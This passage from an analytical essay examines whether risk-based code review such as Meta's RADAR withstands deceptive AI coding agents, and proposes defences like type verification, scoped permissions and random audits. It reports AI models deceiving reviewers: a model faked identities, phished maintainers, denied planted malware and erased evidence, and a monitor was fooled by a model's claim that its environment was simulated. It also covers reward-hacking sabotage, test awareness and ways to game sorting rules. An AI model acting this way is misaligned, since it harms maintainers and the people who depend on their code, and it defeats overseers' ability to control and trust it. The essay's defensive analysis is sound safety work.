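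Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, so unmeasured differences could explain part of the results. The rules and the mix of changes also shifted as the system expanded. Counts of reverts and incidents miss some harm, because developers can fix a fault without declaring an incident, and it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused a problem. Meta has extensive automated testing and releases changes in stages, so a company without these might get worse results.

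A randomized trial would remove the selection effect. Meta could take changes that RADAR was ready to approve, send a randomly chosen half to human reviewers, and compare the two groups. Because incidents are so rare, the trial would have to be very large or count smaller faults as well.

Meta relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50, and afterward 60.31% of eligible changes were approved. The paper doesn't give the earlier rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. It reports no drop in safety, but gives only overall totals and doesn't compare incidents before and after.

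The paper's main claim about speed is that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This is impossible, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The authors may have meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would be a reduction of about 77%. They also report that the median time spent in review was 35% lower, which is possible.

### The case for sorting

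The best argument for sorting changes by risk is that reviewers have limited time and accidents are concentrated in certain changes. A team that can closely review only 100 of its 1,000 changes will see six of the ten harmful ones if it chooses them using the score in Adams and colleagues' example. It would have to review about 600 randomly chosen changes to see as many.

To save time, a team that doesn't sort changes by risk can review them all quickly, which probably means missing more flaws, or let them pile up. It can also block all changes during important periods, as Prime Video does, but this delays harmless changes and makes urgent updates harder to handle. A risk score lets a team adjust how many changes it holds back. In 2024 Meta held back 5% of changes on weekends, when fewer engineers were available to fix problems, and up to 50% when many people were using its products.

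A project can still run automated tests on all low-risk changes and send a small random sample of them to human reviewers. If the reviewers find more flaws in the sample than the score predicts, the team knows its threshold is too lenient.

This argument assumes that harmful changes resemble those that caused trouble before. That is reasonable for accidents, and Meta's figures support it. But someone who hides harmful code on purpose may choose a change that looks nothing like a past accident, and Adams and colleagues report no test of RADAR against deliberate deception. Their incident rate is not enough to show that RADAR catches such changes, because a backdoor causes no incident until someone uses it.

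## Whether sorting holds up against a coding agent that deceives

RADAR's low incident rate comes from changes whose authors, as far as anyone knows, had nothing to hide. A deceptive agent has a reason to pick whichever kind of change gets the lightest review. The argument against relying on risk sorting in that case has five premises:

1. A change can look low-risk by its location or declared type and still alter behavior.
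2. An agent can learn or guess which changes count as low-risk.
3. Those changes get less scrutiny.
4. The checks that remain may miss a deliberate flaw.
5. Some agents would act this way.

If all five hold, a good record on accidents doesn't show that sorting works against an author who chooses the category. The evidence about code and code review is strong, but the evidence about what agents will do is weaker because it comes from a few incidents and simulations.

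### When a low-risk change alters behavior

The xz attacker kept most of a backdoor in test files, and the axios malware reached many projects through a one-line version update. Many teams review both kinds of change lightly.

A supporter of sorting could argue that those teams drew their categories too broadly, and that a program should confirm each label. A program can confirm a formatting label by comparing syntax trees, but most of the other kinds of change that RADAR's AI reviewer counts as safe have no equivalent check. Code labeled as unused may still be in use, as when Rope deleted a method from TextBlob that other code relied on. A new log message can write a password to a file that many people can read. The premise is therefore true of most categories in use today.

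### Learning the rule

Many projects keep their sorting rules, such as the CODEOWNERS file and the settings that skip tests for certain folders, in the repository, which a coding agent can usually access. An agent could also make a good guess at the rules without reading them. Language models learn from public code and its history, which includes many typo fixes and version updates, and Meta has published its list of safe categories.

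A company can keep its risk score and threshold secret, so that an agent that guesses wrong sends its change to a careful reviewer. Secrecy helps with borderline changes but does less to hide the general pattern, since almost any developer would expect a comment edit to score lower than a change to the login code. An agent that submits hundreds of changes could also see which ones a person comments on, though it would learn less if it started each task without a record of earlier ones.

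Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defense works, a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for ciphers in 1883. By that standard, a sorting rule should remain safe even if the project publishes it.

### Less scrutiny by design

This premise is hard to dispute, because risk sorting exists to reduce the review that some changes get. Some of RADAR's changes reach Meta's code without human review, and a GitHub project can now let Copilot's approval replace a person's.

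For some changes, less human review may well involve as much scrutiny, because an AI reviewer reads every line that a tired person might only skim. But Meta still sends the riskier changes to people, presumably because it expects them to catch things that the AI reviewer misses. The premise only requires one category to get less review than another, even if the lighter review is good, because the difference gives a deceptive author a reason to prefer that category.

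### What the remaining checks miss

Tests and reviewers miss a lot even when nobody is hiding anything. SemaDiff missed 42 of 95 behavior changes, and 41% of the reviewers in Braz and colleagues' first experiment missed a vulnerability despite a warning. An author who wants a flaw to go unnoticed can choose one that is harder to find than the average accidental flaw.

Several imperfect checks can catch most flaws if they fail independently. If three such checks each miss 30% of flaws, only 2.7% get past all three. But if the checks share a weakness, such as relying on the author's unverified description of the change, as many as 30% could get through.

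An author's explanation can mislead an automated check. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Anthropic tested whether a new AI monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the incidents. The monitor would have missed the PyPI upload because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed.

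The same type of monitor caught the other incidents. Anthropic also has live monitors that can block an agent's actions as it works, and these caught this kind of behavior reliably. A project that runs its own agents can use similar monitors, but a maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger's agent normally has only the diff and the description.

### Mismatched descriptions in ordinary agent work

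Whether agents would exploit all this is a separate question from how often their descriptions are wrong. The 1.7% rate of bad mismatches that Gong and colleagues found is an average, and the rate differed about twentyfold between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Badly mismatched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% |
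| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% |

Many of the mismatches behind Copilot's high rate were probably unfinished work. In 74% of the Copilot cases that the team sorted by type, the description claimed changes that the code didn't contain. Maintainers accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's badly mismatched pull requests. The team advises reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The Claude Code figure comes from two pull requests, which are too few to tell us much.

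The rate also depended on the declared type. The least reliable labels were two that suggest nothing important has changed, "chore" (routine maintenance) at 4.0% and "refactor" at 3.5%. The rate was 2.1% for bug fixes, 1.5% for new features, and 1.0% each for documentation and test changes.

None of these figures measures deception. The team's score rates how well a description's length, the file types it mentions and its wording fit the change, on a scale from 0 to 1:

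score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × wording

A score below 0.61 counts as a bad mismatch. If a description claims new tests but the change contains none, and everything else fits, the score is 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6, just below the threshold.

A description that fits in all three respects scores 1, whatever the code does. The xz commit that added the backdoor's test files would probably have scored well, because its label said it added test files and it did. An abandoned draft may score badly even though nobody meant to mislead. A deceptive agent has a strong incentive to write a description that fits, so it could even lower the mismatch rate.

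People's descriptions don't seem to be any better. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 by humans. It used two language models to convert the descriptions and code into lists of numbers, then calculated how similar they were. Average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people with one model, and 0.83 and 0.78 with the other. The comparison leaves out rejected pull requests, which contained most of the bad mismatches in Gong and colleagues' study. Still, it suggests that a project can't identify deceptive agents just by looking for sloppy descriptions.

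### The AISI incident

The clearest public case of an agent deceiving reviewers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, it was running exercises in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do.

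In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, some of them aimed at real people and organizations. Most were part of one sustained effort by one agent rather than separate attacks. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

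Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows the most serious case. Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the exercise, found an unrelated open-source project, and apparently mistook it for part of the task. It then submitted a pull request titled "Fix crash by adding fallback", which contained malicious code. The agent used a second account to pose as another person and endorse the change. It also emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names.

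Another GitHub user then warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. Mythos 5 denied it and used its second account to claim that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. A summary of the model's reasoning includes a plan to make this support look independent. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and called the malicious part an accident. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It failed because a human maintainer refused to approve the change.

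AISI noticed the attack by other means when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system through an anonymity network on July 28. It stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm but concedes that only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome in several cases.

This fits the definition of a deceptive agent, whatever the model believed about its situation, because the agent misrepresented a change to get it accepted. It doesn't show an agent exploiting a sorting rule, since a bug fix from a stranger normally goes to a reviewer, as this one did. The false endorsement matters more for sorting because it was meant to provide reassurance that a busy maintainer might rely on. On GitHub, approval from an account without write access doesn't count toward a required approval, so the second account could influence the maintainer's judgment but couldn't supply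 the required approval.

The incident also shows how agents could share what they learn about a project's rules. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in later runs found and used them.

AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident. It observed only a few events, under conditions that ordinary users don't have. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by exceeding its limits, but in others it behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay away from outside systems. AISI also couldn't determine when the model recognized that its targets were real. Willison called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open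 internet access and no filters.

### AISI's later review

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much the model's claims about a simulation explained its behaviour. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary and continues from there. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue while another AI system imitated the internet, so that nothing the model sent could reach anyone.

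After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

When asked, the model often argued that the maintainer was simulated, but its arguments were weak. One was that the repository contained a `CLAUDE.md` file, although such files are common in projects run by people who use AI tools. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue the task. In code review, asking an agent whether its change is safe may therefore produce an honest answer that has no effect on what the agent does next.

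To see whether other models would behave in the same way, the team built 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

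The low rates for the newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret. These models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their conduct was being tested, so they may have behaved better or only recognized the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in just 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might act differently with real ones.

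The models' stated reasons for stopping also differed. For most of the newer models, the main reason was that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. For Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the reasons were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's rate of zero might therefore not hold where an attack was easier.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested only security exercises, where the goal is to attack something, so the rates don't estimate how often an agent would deceive people during everyday programming. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to review the incident. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic analyzed AISI's records itself and judged the conduct severe.

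### Anthropic's own incidents

The four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment also happened during security exercises, but in those the models had internet access by mistake, and their instructions said they had none. The assessment excludes the AISI incident, and its conclusion is milder. Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness, but no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

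In the PyPI case, 15 outside systems installed Mythos 5's package. They probably all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real company's database. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

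Mythos 5 therefore hid its conduct in AISI's test but not in Anthropic's. One possible explanation is that the agent had someone to persuade only in AISI's test, where the open-source project had a maintainer who could refuse. In Anthropic's test, the agent could upload a package to PyPI without anyone's approval. Neither organization tested this explanation, but if it is correct, it would matter for code review, where someone or something can always refuse.

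In July, Anthropic wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it considered that claim too strong because the claim rested on what the models had said about themselves. A project that asks an agent to explain its change also relies on the agent's own account.

### Agents that work for their own developers

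In all of these incidents, agents attacked outsiders. Risk sorting inside a company has to withstand an agent that instead plants a flaw in the company's own code, and the evidence on whether sorting can do this is mixed.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in some of the work, which may be a nuisance but, unlike covert sabotage, is visible.

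However, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study, found that sabotage can develop without anyone training a model to do it. The researchers gave a model information about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without properly doing the task, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They also trained it on programming tasks where such tricks worked. When they later asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of attempts. That figure isn't an estimate for any released model, because the researchers deliberately set up the conditions for cheating.

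There is therefore good evidence that some agents would deceive outsiders during a difficult security task. Deception by an agent doing routine work on its own company's code remains a plausible risk, but no public incident described here confirms it.

### Why accident rates don't carry over

When a flaw is accidental, the task determines which category of change it appears in. A developer who needs to fix the login page edits the login code, and any mistake ends up there, so a score based on past incidents can help identify which changes to check. A deceptive author decides on the flaw first and can then look for a category in which to submit it.

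Suppose one team uses a score to flag changes for careful review, and the flagged changes contain 60% of all accidental flaws. Reviewers find 60% of the flaws in those changes, and occasional audits catch 3% of the flaws in the rest. Another team reviews every change in a hurry, without sorting, and catches 30% of the flaws. These numbers are illustrative, and the 30% in particular is a guess.

| | Accidental flaws caught | Flaws caught if the author always chooses the low-risk group |
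|---|---|---|
| Sorted by risk | 37% | 3% |
| All reviewed in a hurry | 30% | 30% |

Sorting catches about 37% of accidents (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 3%), which is better than hurried review. But when the author chooses the category, sorting catches only a tenth as many problems as hurried review. A team that measures only accidents would therefore see an improvement.

A company might reasonably accept this if nearly all the flaws in its software are accidents and no single low-risk change can do much damage, because sorting still makes the software safer overall. The argument matters most for code where one deliberate flaw could be disastrous, such as a library that many servers load.

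### Checking the declared type

The most direct remedy is to have a program verify each change's declared type. If the check fails or is inconclusive, the change gets a full review. An agent then gains nothing by calling a change "formatting", because the label takes effect only if the syntax tree is unchanged.

How much a program can confirm depends on the type of change:

| Declared type | What a program can confirm | What remains unknown |
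|---|---|---|
| Formatting | The syntax tree is the same | Changes to comments that tools act on |
| Comment edit | The compiled program is the same | Effects on tools that read comments |
| Version update | Only the expected lines changed, and the package matches its hash | Whether the new package is safe |
| New tests | Only test files changed, and the product builds without them | Whether the tests are any good, and what they do when they run |
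| Refactoring | Existing tests still pass, or the compiled output is the same | Behavior that the tests don't cover, if the output differs |

Only the first two offer strong evidence about the program itself. A project that gives refactorings light review because their tests pass is still trusting the author for everything the tests don't cover. The checks also have to run from settings that the change can't alter, or an agent could change the checks and the code together.

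### Limiting what a category can touch

A project can also limit the damage from a wrongly sorted change. For example, it can allow an agent assigned to correct documentation to edit only a short list of text files that neither the build nor the tests read. The agent then can't alter the product through that task, whatever it writes in the description.

The limits need to be technical, because models don't reliably follow instructions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then. AISI now recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may exceed its task, and that they limit in advance what it can do.

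The drawback is that useful changes often cross categories. A good bug fix comes with a test and perhaps a corrected manual page, and splitting it into three pull requests would make it harder to understand. Such a change can get a full review instead. The extra reviewing may be manageable for agents' work, since Ogenrwot and Businge found that agents' merged pull requests tend to be smaller and touch fewer files than people's.

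### Auditing at random

Random audits don't require anyone to predict which category a deceptive author will choose. After authors submit their changes, the project randomly picks some of the low-risk ones for full review. An agent that knows the audit rate still doesn't know which changes will be audited.

Suppose a project audits 5% of its low-risk changes, and the reviewer finds a flaw 60% of the time, about the rate for forewarned reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment. The chance of catching a particular bad change is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. If an agent submits twenty bad changes, the chance that all of them get through is 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 54%, so the audits catch at least one about 46% of the time. Higher audit rates help considerably:

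| Audit rate | Chance of catching one bad change | Chance of catching at least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 46% |
| 10% | 6% | 71% |
| 20% | 12% | 92% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that each change has an independent chance of detection. That could be wrong if an agent repeats the same kind of flaw. Suppose there is a 60% chance that reviewers can recognize that kind of flaw, in which case they find it in every change they audit, and otherwise they never find it. The chance of catching at least one of the twenty changes at a 5% audit rate then falls from 46% to about 38%, and no amount of auditing can raise it above 60%.

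The 60% detection rate is probably also too high for deliberate flaws, because the vulnerabilities in that experiment were entirely visible in the diff. If reviewers found only 20% of deliberate flaws, a 5% audit would catch any given bad change 1% of the time and at least one of twenty about 18% of the time. Telling the auditors to look for security problems should help, given how much a similar instruction improved detection in Braz and colleagues' second experiment.

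Catching one deliberate flaw can help more than these percentages suggest, because the project can then go back through everything the same agent has submitted, as the Linux developers did with the University of Minnesota's patches. This requires a reliable record of which agent and model version wrote each change. The prospect of such an audit may deter a person, who could lose a job if caught, but whether a comparable threat would deter an agent is an open question.

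Audits also take time. Auditing 5% of the 331,720 changes that RADAR added to Meta's code would have required about 16,600 extra reviews, and auditing 20% about 66,300. An audit after a merge may come too late, since the code could already be running. For a single change that could do great damage, a 3% chance of detection is almost no protection. Changes that can reach login code, release scripts or the sorting rules should always get a full review before merging, however harmless they look.
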